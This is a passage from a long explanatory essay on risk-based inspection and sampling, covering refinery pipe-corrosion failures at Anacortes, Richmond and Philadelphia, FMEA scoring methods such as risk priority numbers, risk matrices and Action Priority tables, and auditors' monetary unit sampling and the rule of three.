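- It assumed that the wall thinned evenly, and engineers could not tell how to apply it to local damage.
- Its developers had smoothed the figures without documenting how, which made them hard to defend.

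In 2016, API replaced the table for most kinds of thinning with a calculation that uses the item's strength and design minimum thickness. This addressed much of the complaint about thinning, but the table remained in use for tank bottoms and some kinds of cracking.

A more serious problem arises when the engineering knowledge behind the probability is wrong. In April 2010 a heat exchanger burst at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and killed seven workers. Hot hydrogen had weakened the steel. Engineers judged the danger of such damage from the *Nelson curves*, which are based on failures reported by industry and mark the temperatures and pressures that a given steel can withstand. Modelling after the accident placed the exchanger on the safe side of the curve, and investigators counted at least eight other cases in which hydrogen had damaged equipment that was supposedly in the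 safe zone. The refinery had also relied on estimates of the exchanger's operating conditions rather than measuring them at the hottest points.

Clarke blames a narrow inspection programme and an unwillingness to investigate equipment that seemed low-risk. A plant that wrongly rates an item as safe tends not to inspect it, and so does not collect the evidence that would correct the rating. One way to catch such errors is to inspect low-risk items occasionally for damage that the model does not predict, provided the technique can find that damage. Hydrogen damage is very hard to find, so the US accident investigators recommended more resistant steel.

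Kaley now wants API to retire RP 581's method, while crediting it with changing how the industry behaves. The method is *semi-quantitative*, meaning it multiplies generic failure rates by adjustment factors instead of fully modelling each item's failure. Its developers settled for this in the early 1990s because they thought the computers of the time couldn't handle a fully quantitative method. Unexpected leaks still happen, and Kaley argues that better data and AI models now make a fully quantitative successor possible.

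One reason to keep it is that its simplicity was deliberate. An inspector can see which factor raised an item's ranking and dispute it, which is harder with a large statistical model. A more complex model would also need more data on failures. Reynolds called for an industry database of failures in 1995, and Gul still lists the volume of data and the range of expertise needed among the practical difficulties of running a programme. More computing power would let engineers replace the crude averages, but it would not make up for missing measurements. Two refinery accidents show how much can depend on one missing measurement.

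### The component that nobody measured

Inspectors cannot measure a whole refinery's pipework, so they divide it into *circuits*, lengths of pipe that carry similar fluids in similar conditions, and measure the wall thickness at chosen points on each one. Engineers treat these readings as representative of the rest of the circuit. In WHYY's *Faulty, old pipe caused PES refinery explosion*, the engineering professor John Jechura offers a rule of thumb for where to look. He recommends places where the flow changes direction, such as elbows and junctions, because corrosion is usually worst there.

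On 6 August 2012, an eight-inch pipe carrying hot oil burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The vapour caught fire about two minutes later. Six employees had minor injuries, and about 15,000 people in the area sought medical treatment. Claims Journal (2012) reported that parts of the pipe had lost about 80% of their thickness.

The CSB, the US government board that investigates chemical accidents, traced the thinning to sulphur in the oil. Sulphur can corrode steel with less than 0.10% silicon up to sixteen times as fast as steel with more. The 52-inch section that burst contained 0.01% silicon, while the elbow next to it contained 0.16% and had thinned far less. Chevron had 24 measuring points on the circuit but none on that section. It relied mainly on readings from elbows and other fittings, which generally contain more silicon because of the way they are made. It was therefore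 measuring mostly the parts that corroded slowest, although checking elbows would have been sensible for many other kinds of corrosion.

The CSB had twelve samples from the line tested, and six were low in silicon. If half of the components were low in silicon, five chosen at random would have had a 97% chance of including at least one low-silicon component. The 24 readings were therefore more than enough, but Chevron would have learned more from a few in randomly chosen places.

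Chevron also had direct warnings. An inspection in 2002 found accelerated corrosion in the section that later burst, but the refinery did not add a measuring point there and never inspected the section again. In 2009 the company's specialists recommended inspecting every component of pipes exposed to this kind of corrosion. According to ISHN's *Chevron could have prevented Richmond refinery accident*, staff made at least six recommendations in ten years to inspect the pipe more closely or upgrade its steel. Managers relied on reassuring readings from the fittings and refused several requests to replace the pipe. The refinery should have followed the rule given by Ronald Haupt, a mechanical engineer quoted by Claims Journal, that inspectors who find a thin patch should keep extending the inspection until it is clear that the rest of the pipe is safe.

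A pipe elbow burst at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery on 21 June 2019, in a unit that used hydrofluoric acid, which is highly toxic. The resulting fire and explosions slightly injured six people, threw a 38,000-pound piece of a vessel across the Schuylkill River and caused an estimated $750 million in damage. Five days later, the company announced that it would close the refinery.

CSB's *Fire and Explosions at Philadelphia Energy Solutions Refinery Hydrofluoric Acid Alkylation Unit* (2022) again found a component, here a pipe elbow, made of different steel from the parts around it. Nickel and copper made up 2.58% of the elbow but 0.03% or less of those parts, and steel rich in these metals corrodes faster in hydrofluoric acid. Someone had stamped the elbow with the grade the plant's specification required, over the fainter name of another steel. When the refinery first chose its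 measuring points in 1973, its inspectors assumed the circuit would corrode evenly. Successive owners added points, bringing the total from 41 in 2002 to 141 in 2019, but none was on this elbow.

The thickness of one pipe elbow can be a misleading guide to the condition of the next. Both elbows had walls 0.322 inches thick in 1973, and the refinery's rule was to replace pipe that had thinned to 0.180 inches. In 2019 the elbow adjacent to the one that burst still averaged 0.306 inches. At that rate it would have taken about 400 years to reach the limit. The elbow that burst was only 0.011 inches thick at its thinnest point. If it corroded steadily, it passed the limit in the mid-1990s, after about 21 years, and stayed in service for about 25 more.

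Random selection would have helped less here than at Richmond, because only one of the components tested was unusual. If one component in a circuit of 500 is weak, 141 random readings have only a 28% chance of including it. Adding more readings improves the odds slowly, and being sure of finding it requires measuring every component.

A better risk formula would not have prevented the accident at either refinery. Chevron's specialists had written in 2009 that this kind of corrosion was especially likely to end in a burst and a large fire, and the dangers of hydrofluoric acid were well known. But the engineers underestimated the probability of failure because their thickness readings came from sounder components, and RP 581's formula would have given a low damage factor for the same readings. A thickness reading is evidence about the rest of a circuit only if the rest is made of similar steel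 and corrodes in a similar way.

After the Philadelphia accident, API revised its separate guidance on hydrofluoric acid units. Refiners now have to inspect every carbon steel component and weld in the zones they have identified as prone to this corrosion, so they use risk to choose the zones but not to choose what to inspect within them. For pipes like the one at Richmond, the CSB thought better steel was more effective than more inspection. Steel with at least 9% chromium resists sulphur much better and varies much less from one component to the next, and inspectors can confirm its composition with a hand-held instrument.

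## Criticality ranking in failure mode and effects analysis

Both refineries judged the pipe that burst by readings from its neighbours. A team can look for such blind spots in advance by listing every way each part of a product, or each step of a process, might fail. Engineers call this *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) and use it to rank the failures and decide which to deal with first. The US government published a version in 1949, according to Flaig's *Rethinking Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2015). Car makers and hospitals have since adopted it, and a team could use it on an AI agent's output in much the same way.

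### Filling in the worksheet

The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* (1980), better known as MIL-STD-1629A, sets out the steps. Analysts define the system, draw diagrams of how its parts depend on one another, and ask how each part could fail. A part might start too early, fail to start or stop, work intermittently, or lose some or all of its output. For each *failure mode*, or way of failing, they record the likely causes and the effects on the part, the assembly around it and the whole system. They also note how someone would detect the failure.

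Here is one invented row for the factory that bolts lids onto pressurised tanks.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Process step | Tighten the bolts on the lid |
| Failure mode | A bolt stays loose |
| Effect | The lid leaks during the pressure test and can injure a worker without warning |
| Cause | The torque wrench has drifted out of adjustment |
| Existing check | A worker tests each bolt with a second wrench |
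| Severity | 10 |
| Occurrence | 5 (about one bolt in 2,000) |
| Detection | 7 |

The scores follow car-industry criteria that Maisano, Franceschini and Antonelli (2020) reproduce in *dP-FMEA*. Each runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). A detection score of 10 means no existing check would find the fault, and 1 means the design makes the fault impossible.

Analysts normally treat each failure as the only one in the system. The Department of Defense made an exception for undetectable failures, for which analysts must also consider a second failure. If one of a tank's two relief valves could stick for years without anyone noticing, they must consider what happens if the other sticks too. Even so, *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) lists failures that need several events at once among the things FMEA handles badly.

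### The criticality number

The military method keeps severity and probability apart. Analysts first put each failure mode in one of four categories, according to the worst effect it could have:

- Category I, catastrophic: it may kill someone or destroy the aircraft, tank or ship.
- Category II, critical: it may cause severe injury, or enough damage to lose the mission.
- Category III, marginal: it may cause minor injury or damage, or a delay.
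- Category IV, minor: it only causes an unscheduled repair.

They then calculate a *criticality number* for each failure mode:

Cm = β × α × λp × t.

Here λp is the part's failure rate per hour and t is the mission length in hours, so λp × t is the expected number of failures per mission. The *failure mode ratio* α is the share of those failures that take this form, and β is the chance that such a failure leads to the loss described by its category.

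Suppose a fuel pump fails ten times in a million hours and a flight lasts four hours. The pump then fails 40 times per million flights. The invented figures below divide those failures among three failure modes.

| Failure mode | Category | α | β | Cm per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow stops | I | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Pump leaks fuel | I | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Flow weakens | III | 0.5 | 1 | 20 |

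The pump's criticality number is 6.8 for Category I and 20 for Category III. Analysts add the numbers within a category but never across categories. They plot them on a chart with severity on the horizontal axis and criticality on the vertical axis. Someone still has to judge how many delays matter as much as one lost aircraft.

All four factors are real quantities, so it makes sense to multiply them, but the data are hard to get. β is the analyst's own judgement, and so is α when no records exist. Without failure rates, analysts use five levels of probability instead, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely". The standard suggests calling a failure mode frequent if it accounts for more than 20% of the item's overall probability of failure. As worded, a mode that causes a quarter of an item's failures would count as frequent even if the item almost never fails.

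### The risk priority number

Car makers and many other firms have long ranked failure modes without failure rates, by multiplying the three scores to get a *risk priority number* (RPN) between 1 and 1,000. The loose bolt scores 10 × 5 × 7 = 350. The team starts with the highest numbers and stops when it runs out of time or money. Some customers require action on any RPN above a fixed number, although Barsalou cites several writers who advise against such thresholds.

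The product of the three scores can rank a minor failure above a dangerous one. A failure with scores of 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection gets 40, while one with three scores of 4 gets 64. On the car-industry scales, a team following this ranking would deal with some rework at the assembly station before a danger to someone's life.

Nobody can tell from the scores whether that order is right. It could be, since a severe failure may be so rare and so easy to catch that it carries little risk. Suppose the injury would cost $10 million and the rework $20. On the published scale, an occurrence score of 2 means at most one fault per million units, and a score of 4 means about 100. If the existing checks miss 1% of the dangerous faults and 5% of the others, the expected loss per million units is up to $100,000 from the dangerous faults and $100 from the others. If the injury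 cost only $5,000, the rework would be the larger loss, yet the scores could stay the same.

The underlying mistake is treating ranks as measurements. Ranks are *ordinal*, meaning that they give an order but not the distances between items. Suppose the severity scale's top grade were labelled 20 instead of 10. The order of severity would stay the same, but the first product would become 80, and the dangerous failure would come first. Because the ranking of the products depends on an arbitrary choice of label, it is not a ranking of risk. The published occurrence scale also has very uneven steps. A score of 5 stands for a probability of about 0.05% and a score of 10 for about 10%, so doubling the score from 5 to 10 multiplies the probability by 200.

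Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, points out that the 1,000 possible sets of scores produce only 120 different products. For example, a safety failure that occurs without warning in a third of vehicles scores 360, the same as a flaw in the finish that affects just as many. They tie only because engineers have a fair chance of catching the safety failure before production.

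*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) repeats a related complaint by J. B. Bowles. With severity listed first, the scores 3, 8, 8 and 8, 3, 8 both multiply to 192. Raising severity by one point adds 64 in the first case but 24 in the second, so the same disagreement about severity can change the product a lot or very little.

### Alternatives to multiplying the scores

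Wheeler would write the three scores side by side as a code and sort by severity first, then occurrence, then detection. This respects the order of the ranks but gives severity too much priority. On Wheeler's five-point scales, a failure coded 511 would rank above one coded 455, even though the first almost never happens and the second happens all the time and is as hard as possible to detect.

Flaig instead replaces the severity score with the cost of a failure and the occurrence score with its probability, then multiplies them to get an expected loss, as in the break-even rule. But Flaig then divides the result by 11 minus the detection score, which is still a rank. Using the catch rate s would avoid this, since the expected loss from defects that get past the check is p × (1 − s) × k₂. The team then has to estimate p, s and k₂, including a price for injuries, which it could avoid when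 using scores.

### Risk matrices

A *risk matrix* replaces multiplication with a table. Its rows are bands of probability, its columns are bands of severity, and each cell has a priority such as low, medium or high. Reynolds's five-by-five grid for refinery units was a risk matrix of this kind.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that each cell covers a wide range of risks. If a cell contains probabilities from 1% to 10% and losses from $10,000 to $100,000, hazards with expected losses anywhere from $100 to $10,000 get the same priority.

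A matrix can also reverse the order of two risks. Suppose probability and impact both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix divides each at 0.5. A hazard is low priority if both values are below 0.5, high if both are above, and medium otherwise. One hazard has a probability of 0.6 and an impact of 0.15, so its priority is medium and its risk, the product of the two, is 0.09. Another has a probability of 0.4 and an impact of 0.35, so its priority is low even though its risk is 0.14.

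In both cases the probability and the impact add up to 0.75. If that were true of every hazard on the list, every medium hazard would carry less risk than every low one, and a manager would do better by choosing at random. Cox found that matrices can be worse than random in this way when more severe hazards tend to be less frequent. Many real lists follow that pattern, since firms usually deal with anything both severe and frequent before it gets onto a list.

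Careful design does not remove the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's proof that three modest requirements almost determine the layout of a risk matrix. Every hazard rated high must carry more risk than every hazard rated low, a small change must not move a hazard straight from low to high, and equal risks should get equal ratings as far as a grid allows. Only one layout of a three-by-three matrix with three ratings meets these requirements. Every cell in the lowest band of probability or impact is rated low, only the cell with the highest probability and impact is rated high, and the rest are medium. If the bands are equally wide, a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome is rated low, although some hazards rated medium carry less than half as much risk.

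### The Action Priority table

In 2019, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and the Verband der Automobilindustrie (VDA), which set FMEA rules for the US and German car industries, published a joint handbook. It replaces the RPN with a table that converts a team's three scores into an *Action Priority* of high, medium or low. The part of the table for the most severe failures, those with a severity of 9 or 10, looks like this.

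| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 6–7 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

For a high priority, the team must improve its controls or write down why the present ones are good enough. For a medium priority it should do one or the other, and for a low priority it may do nothing.

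The table gives severity the most weight and detection the least, in line with Deming's preference for preventing defects over catching them. Barsalou compares severity, occurrence and detection scores of 10, 6 and 2 with scores of 2, 6 and 10. Both have an RPN of 120, but the first now has a high priority and the second a low one. The loose bolt also has a high priority. If the factory installs a device that locks the tank in place until every bolt is tight, the bolt's detection score falls from 7 to 3 and its RPN from 350 to 150, but its Action Priority stays high. The team would have to make loose bolts rarer or justify relying on the device.

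The result is less good for the earlier pair of failures. The one scored 10, 2 and 2 and the one scored 4, 4 and 4 both come out low, so the more dangerous failure now ties with the other instead of ranking below it.

Barsalou also used 10,000 sets of random scores to test whether the table saves work. Acting on every RPN of 100 or more would have taken 5,141 actions, while acting only on high priorities would have taken 3,199. Acting on both high and medium priorities would have taken about 5,250, not significantly different from the RPN rule. A firm could also save work by raising its RPN threshold, so the lower count for high priorities alone is no evidence that the table ranks failures better. The two methods did select different failures, since 249 high-priority failures had an RPN below 100 and 625 low-priority failures had an RPN of 100 or more. Real worksheets will have a different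 mix of scores.

Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues (2022), in *FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities*, observe that the table groups the ten possible scores into only four or five bands, which don't always match those in the handbook's scoring tables. They also consider the table unbalanced, because 62 of its 100 cells are low, 16 medium and 22 high. Panyukov, Nenashev and colleagues (2024), in *Improvement of the Risk Assessment System Based on the FMEA Action Priority*, propose two more symmetrical versions. The imbalance seems a minor fault, because a method for concentrating effort should give most items a low priority.

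The sudden jumps are more serious. With severity 10 and detection 3, a failure is ranked low if its occurrence score is 3 and high if it is 4. A team that can't decide between the two scores is deciding between doing nothing and having to act. Cox's second requirement was meant to prevent this kind of jump. Any failure with an occurrence score of 1 also ranks low, even if it would kill someone and no check could find it. If the team is wrong about the occurrence score, as the engineers at Anacortes were about hydrogen damage, nothing in the ranking will prompt it to look again.

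Assigning priorities also takes judgement, and others might assign them differently. In *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*, Durivage recommends Action Priority but illustrates it with a simpler table, which gives high priority to a failure with the middle rating on all three scales. The AIAG–VDA table gives low priority to a failure that scores 5 on all three.

### Whether two teams agree

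All these methods depend on the list of failures and their scores, which may differ between teams. In 2009, Shebl and colleagues had two groups of hospital staff in the same English health trust separately analyse how their hospitals prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Westgard (2012) summarises the results in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*. Each group listed about 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists. One group's RPNs totalled 1,165 and the other's 4,518, and the groups disagreed on the five most serious failures. They made 26 and 39 recommendations, with nine in common.

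Shebl and colleagues later compared the lists with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant reports, nine described failures that neither group had listed. Seven of these were missed doses, the most common problem in the reports. The groups also gave much higher severity scores than the staff who had reported real incidents. The higher scores are weaker evidence against the groups, because many FMEA procedures base severity on the worst effect a failure could have, and most incidents end less badly. Staff also report only a small share of errors, so the reports are an imperfect standard.

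Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021), in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, found that two teams of pharmacists at a Sri Lankan hospital listed mostly the same possible failures, with 69 of the 90 entries common to both. The teams worked in the same department and had the same facilitator, which may have helped them agree. But their scores differed widely. For copying the wrong dose or frequency onto a label, one team's risk priority number (RPN) was 36 and the other's was 6, on a scale that went up to 100.

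Ashley and Armitage (2010) found in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* that the way a team combines its members' scores can change the ranking of failure modes. They preferred discussion to a purely mathematical procedure because discussion reveals disagreements.

These are small studies of hospital work, where failure rates are harder to obtain than for a mass-produced pump, so engineers with good records might agree more closely. FMEA also takes considerable staff time. Westgard quotes an estimate of 96 hours for a typical hospital analysis, with eight people attending eight 90-minute meetings. Shebl and colleagues still thought it useful for a mixed team to map a process and discuss how it could fail, but they advised hospitals not to rely on FMEA alone to set priorities. A firm can get more from the exercise by merging two teams' lists and checking them against its own incident records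 before anyone assigns a score.

### From ranking to inspection plan

The Department of Defense wanted FMEA to determine where inspectors should look. Designers first had to try to eliminate every Category I and II failure. For each one that remained, they had to list the tests and inspections that would detect it and explain why they had not designed it out. Car makers similarly mark some features of a part as *special characteristics* because a fault in them could affect safety or function. These features may need extra controls to keep them within specification.

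The tank factory could turn its worksheet into a plan like the one below. Every detection score is 10 because the plan starts with no checks in place. The fourth column shows the expected loss that a perfect check would prevent, assuming a loose bolt costs $50,000, a misfitting pipe $200 and a scratch $5.

| Failure | Severity, occurrence, detection | Action Priority | Saving per check | Control |
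|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lid bolt is loose | 10, 5, 10 | High | $25 | Redesign the joint, or check every bolt |
| Inlet pipe does not fit | 6, 6, 10 | Medium | $0.40 | Check a sample from each batch, and the rest if the sample contains a misfit |
| Paint is scratched | 2, 6, 10 | Low | $0.01 | No routine check |
| Lid is made of the wrong steel | 10, 1, 10 | Low | Unknown | Test a few lids from each delivery |

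Sampling would be a poor control for the bolts, because any loose bolt it missed could injure someone. A check on every bolt pays for itself if it costs less than $25. For the inlet pipes, a 50-cent check on every unit would on average cost more than it saves, but sampling can still save money if the misfits come in batches.

Leaving existing checks out of the detection score matters most when a firm is deciding which inspections to drop. Suppose only one bolt in 100,000 is loose, which gives an occurrence score of 3, and an automatic check on every bolt gives a detection score of 3. The failure's Action Priority is then low, and a manager might conclude that the check is unnecessary. Without the check, the detection score would be 10 and the priority would be high.

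Use of the wrong steel ranks low only because the team believes it never happens. The refineries made a similar assumption about their pipes. Testing a few lids from each delivery would soon reveal that a supplier had changed its steel.

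## Audit sampling by risk and amount

The number of lids the factory should test depends on how sure it wants to be about the steel. Auditors have to decide how many invoices to check, and they have worked out the arithmetic in detail. An auditor gives an outside opinion on whether a company's accounts are fair, and usually examines only a small part of the transactions behind them.

The main US rules come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, justifies sampling by weighing the cost and time of examining everything against the consequences of a wrong conclusion. Examining everything is seldom worth it, and auditors promise only *reasonable assurance*, which is less than certainty.

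### What counts as material

Auditors look for *material* misstatements, meaning errors or frauds that would matter to investors. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 11* (since renumbered) uses the US Supreme Court's test, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have thought that it significantly changed the total mix of information available. To plan the audit, the auditor has to express materiality as an amount of money, considering the company's earnings and other factors.

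Suppose a wholesaler earns $8 million a year, and its auditor decides that an error of $400,000 would be material. Customers owe the wholesaler $10 million on unpaid invoices. The auditor sets a smaller limit of $300,000 for errors in this balance, known as the *tolerable misstatement*, because errors in several accounts could add up to more than $400,000.

### The audit risk model

*Audit risk* is the risk that an auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong. Auditors commonly break it into three parts:

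audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

*Inherent risk* is the chance that a material misstatement arises. *Control risk* is the chance that the company's checks fail to prevent or catch it, and *detection risk* is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. As the PCAOB's *AS 1101* explains, inherent and control risk depend on the company, so the auditor can only assess them. The auditor controls detection risk, mainly by choosing what to test and how much.

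If the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, the highest acceptable detection risk is 5% divided by the product of inherent risk and control risk. The table compares two invented wholesalers. One sells through distributors who often return goods, and a single clerk both enters and approves its invoices. The other sells at fixed prices, and a computer matches each invoice to a delivery.

| | High-risk wholesaler | Low-risk wholesaler |
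|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | 100% | 50% |
| Control risk | 100% | 20% |
| Highest acceptable detection risk | 5% | 50% |

At the low-risk firm, the auditor can accept a 50% chance of missing a material misstatement, because only 10% of such misstatements should get past the company's own controls. Together, these figures give the 5% limit on overall risk. Like a refinery's risk target, that limit is a choice, and it need not match the cheapest policy.

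AS 2315 also allows for tests that don't involve individual invoices. For example, an auditor might multiply the number of units shipped by the average price and compare the result with recorded sales. If inherent risk is 100%, control risk is 50% and this comparison has a 30% chance of missing a material misstatement, the auditor can accept a 33% chance that the sample of invoices will miss it too. If those three risks multiply to less than 5%, the auditor may not need a sample. The PCAOB cautions that the model is not a complete formula, though some auditors find it useful for planning.

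### Giving each dollar an equal chance

The auditor now has to turn a detection risk into a number of invoices. *Monetary unit sampling* does this by treating the balance as ten million separate dollars, each with the same chance of selection. When a dollar is selected, the auditor examines the whole invoice that contains it.

For a detection risk of 5%, or 95% confidence, the auditor divides the tolerable misstatement by a *confidence factor* of 3.0. This gives an interval of $100,000, so the auditor selects every 100,000th dollar, or 100 dollars in all. If the random starting point is dollar 37,000, the next selections are dollars 137,000, 237,000 and so on.

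| Invoice | Amount | Dollars it contains | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5,000 | 1 to 5,000 | No |
| B | $60,000 | 5,001 to 65,000 | Yes (37,000) |
| C | $20,000 | 65,001 to 85,000 | No |
| D | $150,000 | 85,001 to 235,000 | Yes (137,000) |
| E | $5,000 | 235,001 to 240,000 | Yes (237,000) |

Any invoice of $100,000 or more must contain a selected dollar, so the auditor always tests it. A $5,000 invoice has a 5% chance.

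Suppose the balance consists of ten invoices of $300,000 and 700 of $10,000. An auditor who picked 100 invoices at random would expect to examine one or two of the large ones and about 14% of the money. An auditor who selected 100 dollars by monetary unit sampling would examine all ten large invoices, each containing three of the selected dollars, and about 70 small ones. That covers 37% of the money with only 80 invoices.

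### Where the factor of 3.0 comes from

If $300,000 of the $10 million is fictitious, a randomly chosen dollar has a 97% chance of being genuine, and the chance that n randomly chosen dollars are all genuine is 0.97ⁿ. For 100 dollars this is 4.8%, so a sample of 100 would include at least one fictitious dollar about 95% of the time.

If a share p of the items is defective, the chance of finding no defects in n random items is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this chance to 5% gives np = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3. The auditor needs about 3/p items, or 100 when p = 3%.

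The factor depends on the confidence level. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, reviewed the methods of seven large firms in *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* (2023). The firms generally required the confidence levels in the table below. The last two columns apply these levels to the $10 million balance, assuming that all of the confidence has to come from the sample.

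| Risk rating | Confidence required | Factor | Selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 95% | 3.0 | 100 |
| High | 90% | 2.3 | 77 |
| Medium | 70% | 1.2 | 40 |
| Low | 33–50% | 0.4–0.7 | 13–23 |

A single rating can therefore change the amount of testing more than sevenfold.

These factors assume that the auditor finds no errors. If one selected invoice is entirely fictitious, the 95% factor rises from 3.0 to 4.74, and the auditor can say only that the overstatement is probably below $474,000. That is over the $300,000 limit, so the auditor has to do more testing or ask the company to correct the balance. An auditor who expects a few errors should start with a larger sample.

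### The rule of three

If an inspector finds no defects in n randomly chosen items, the true defect rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. In an example from the PCAOB's AS 2315, an auditor who finds no missing approvals in 60 payments may conclude that the true rate is probably no more than 5%, which matches the rule's 3/60.

The 95% confidence figure means that if the rate were as high as 3/n, 95% of such samples would contain a defect. FRC describes auditors as interpreting it to mean a 95% probability that the balance is not materially wrong, but that probability also depends on how common such errors are. If nine in ten balances of this kind were overstated by $300,000 and the rest were correct, there would still be a 31% chance that this balance was overstated after a clean sample of 100 dollars. The audit risk model accounts for how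 common errors are by including inherent risk.

The rule also shows that a clean sample is weak evidence about rare, costly errors. Suppose a company makes a million payments a year and 100 of them are bribes, each of which could bring a $500,000 fine. The fines could total $50 million, but a random sample of 300 payments has only a 3% chance of including a bribe. If all 300 are clean, the auditor can conclude only that the rate is below 1%, so there could still be nearly 10,000 bribes. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the auditor would need a clean sample of 30,000 payments.

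Monetary unit sampling avoids this difficulty for overstated invoices, because a company can't overstate an invoice by more than its recorded amount. Any single invoice that could be overstated by $300,000 is large enough that the auditor always tests it. A bribe can cost the company far more than the recorded payment, since a $2,000 payment can lead to a $500,000 fine.

### Testing key items and sampling the rest

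Current standards let auditors combine full testing with sampling. Under the PCAOB's AS 1105, they can test all items, take a sample, or select specific items, such as those that are unusual or suspicious, have a history of error, or exceed a certain amount. Under AS 2315, they should also examine every item for which they aren't willing to accept the risk of sampling, such as one that could exceed the tolerable misstatement by itself. For the wholesaler, that means invoices of $300,000 or more. Monetary unit sampling has a lower threshold of $100,000.

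The international standard, ISA 530, takes a similar approach. Its appendix describes how auditors often divide a population into bands by value so that they can give larger items more attention. Open Risk Manual's *Auditing Standards for Stratified Sampling* reproduces the appendix.

The wholesaler's auditor might examine all ten of the $300,000 invoices, along with 20 invoices for $10,000 each that the company issued on the last day of the year. Those 20 deserve a closer look because companies under pressure to meet a sales target sometimes record sales early. The remaining 680 invoices are worth $6.8 million, and the auditor selects 68 of them. In total, the auditor examines 98 invoices and does not examine the other 612.

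The auditor has to analyze the two sets of results separately, because only the random sample supports an estimate for the unexamined invoices. If five of the 20 year-end invoices are wrong, the auditor can't conclude that a quarter of all invoices are wrong, because those 20 were chosen for looking risky. The auditor also couldn't infer much about the other 680 if all 20 were correct.

Auditors use a different kind of sample to check a company's controls. Under the US Government Accountability Office's audit manual, GAO (2026), they select transactions at random, regardless of amount, because a missing approval on a small payment is as much evidence of a failing control as one on a large payment. For a control that operates more often than weekly, an auditor who expects no failures can test 45 transactions. If all 45 are in order, the auditor has 90% confidence that the failure rate is below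 5%. After one failure, an auditor who had rated control risk as low may raise the rating to moderate, and after more than one the rating becomes high.

The auditor then uses the new rating in the risk model. If inherent risk is 100% and control risk rises from 20% to 100%, the acceptable detection risk falls from 25% to 5%, and the number of dollars selected from the $10 million rises from about 46 to 100. Factories have more formal sampling plans that tighten or relax with results. GAO also tells auditors not to extend a failed sample and then consult the same tables again. A control that is retested whenever it fails is more likely to pass by luck.

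### What the method misses

Selection by recorded amount works poorly for items that are understated or missing from the records. If the wholesaler owes a supplier $50,000 but records the debt as $500, a sampling interval of $100,000 gives the debt a 0.5% chance of selection instead of 50%. If the wholesaler leaves the debt out, the chance is zero, however many recorded debts the auditor tests. The PCAOB's solution in AS 2315 is to sample from a source that would include the missing items. To look for unrecorded debts, an auditor can check whether payments made after the year's end settled older bills. To look for unrecorded sales, the auditor can start from shipping documents.

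The amount recorded is also a poor guide to some kinds of harm. A small payment to a director's relative may matter to investors because of the conflict of interest. The PCAOB requires a lower materiality level for an account where smaller errors would influence investors. But it says auditors can't usually design tests to find errors that matter only because of their nature. An auditor who knows which items are likely to contain such errors can at least examine those items separately, as with the year-end invoices.

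Auditors may also examine a false invoice and believe it. If the wholesaler's auditor catches 80% of the bad invoices he examines, he needs 125 selections instead of 100 for the same confidence. Even testing every item wouldn't make up for a test that cannot reveal the error. Software has made it easy to run some tests on every transaction, but it has the same limit. A program that matches a million invoices to delivery records will find no mismatch where a dishonest manager has forged both.

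The risk ratings are the weakest part of the model. They are meant to be probabilities, so multiplying them makes sense, unlike multiplying the scores in failure mode and effects analysis. But they are mostly the auditor's judgement, and they may not be independent. At the low-risk wholesaler, the auditor judges that the computer stops 80% of misstatements. If half of all misstatements would come from a manager who can override the computer, it stops 80% of only the other half, and the true control risk is 60% instead of 20%. The acceptable detection risk then falls from 50% to 17%, and the auditor should select 60 dollars instead of 23.

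The FRC found no significant deficiencies in the seven firms' written methods, but was more critical of how auditors applied them. It looked at past inspection findings and eight current inspections. Auditors often cut their samples because they believed other tests had given them some assurance, usually without explaining why they believed this. Some had overestimated that assurance and tested too few items to reach a conclusion. *FRC's thematic review of audit sampling*, a summary by the Scottish accountants' institute ICAS, adds that auditors needed to choose key items better.

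### How often auditors misapply it

The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) collects inspection results from its members. Its *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) reports that inspectors examined the sampling in 420 audits of listed companies and found significant deficiencies in 46 (11%), up from 7% in 2021. The rate was 17% in 2016 and 13% in 2017, according to FM magazine's *Global audit inspection findings show modest improvement*.

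The 46 audits had 57 deficiencies between them:

| Deficiency | Number |
|---|---|
| Sample too small | 24 |
| Test did not suit its purpose, or no suitable alternative when one was needed | 16 |
| Sample biased or unrepresentative | 11 |
| Failure to investigate errors or project them to the population | 6 |

A deficiency means that the auditor did not do the work properly, but the accounts may still be correct. The 11% is not an estimate for all audits, because regulators often choose to inspect the ones they consider risky.

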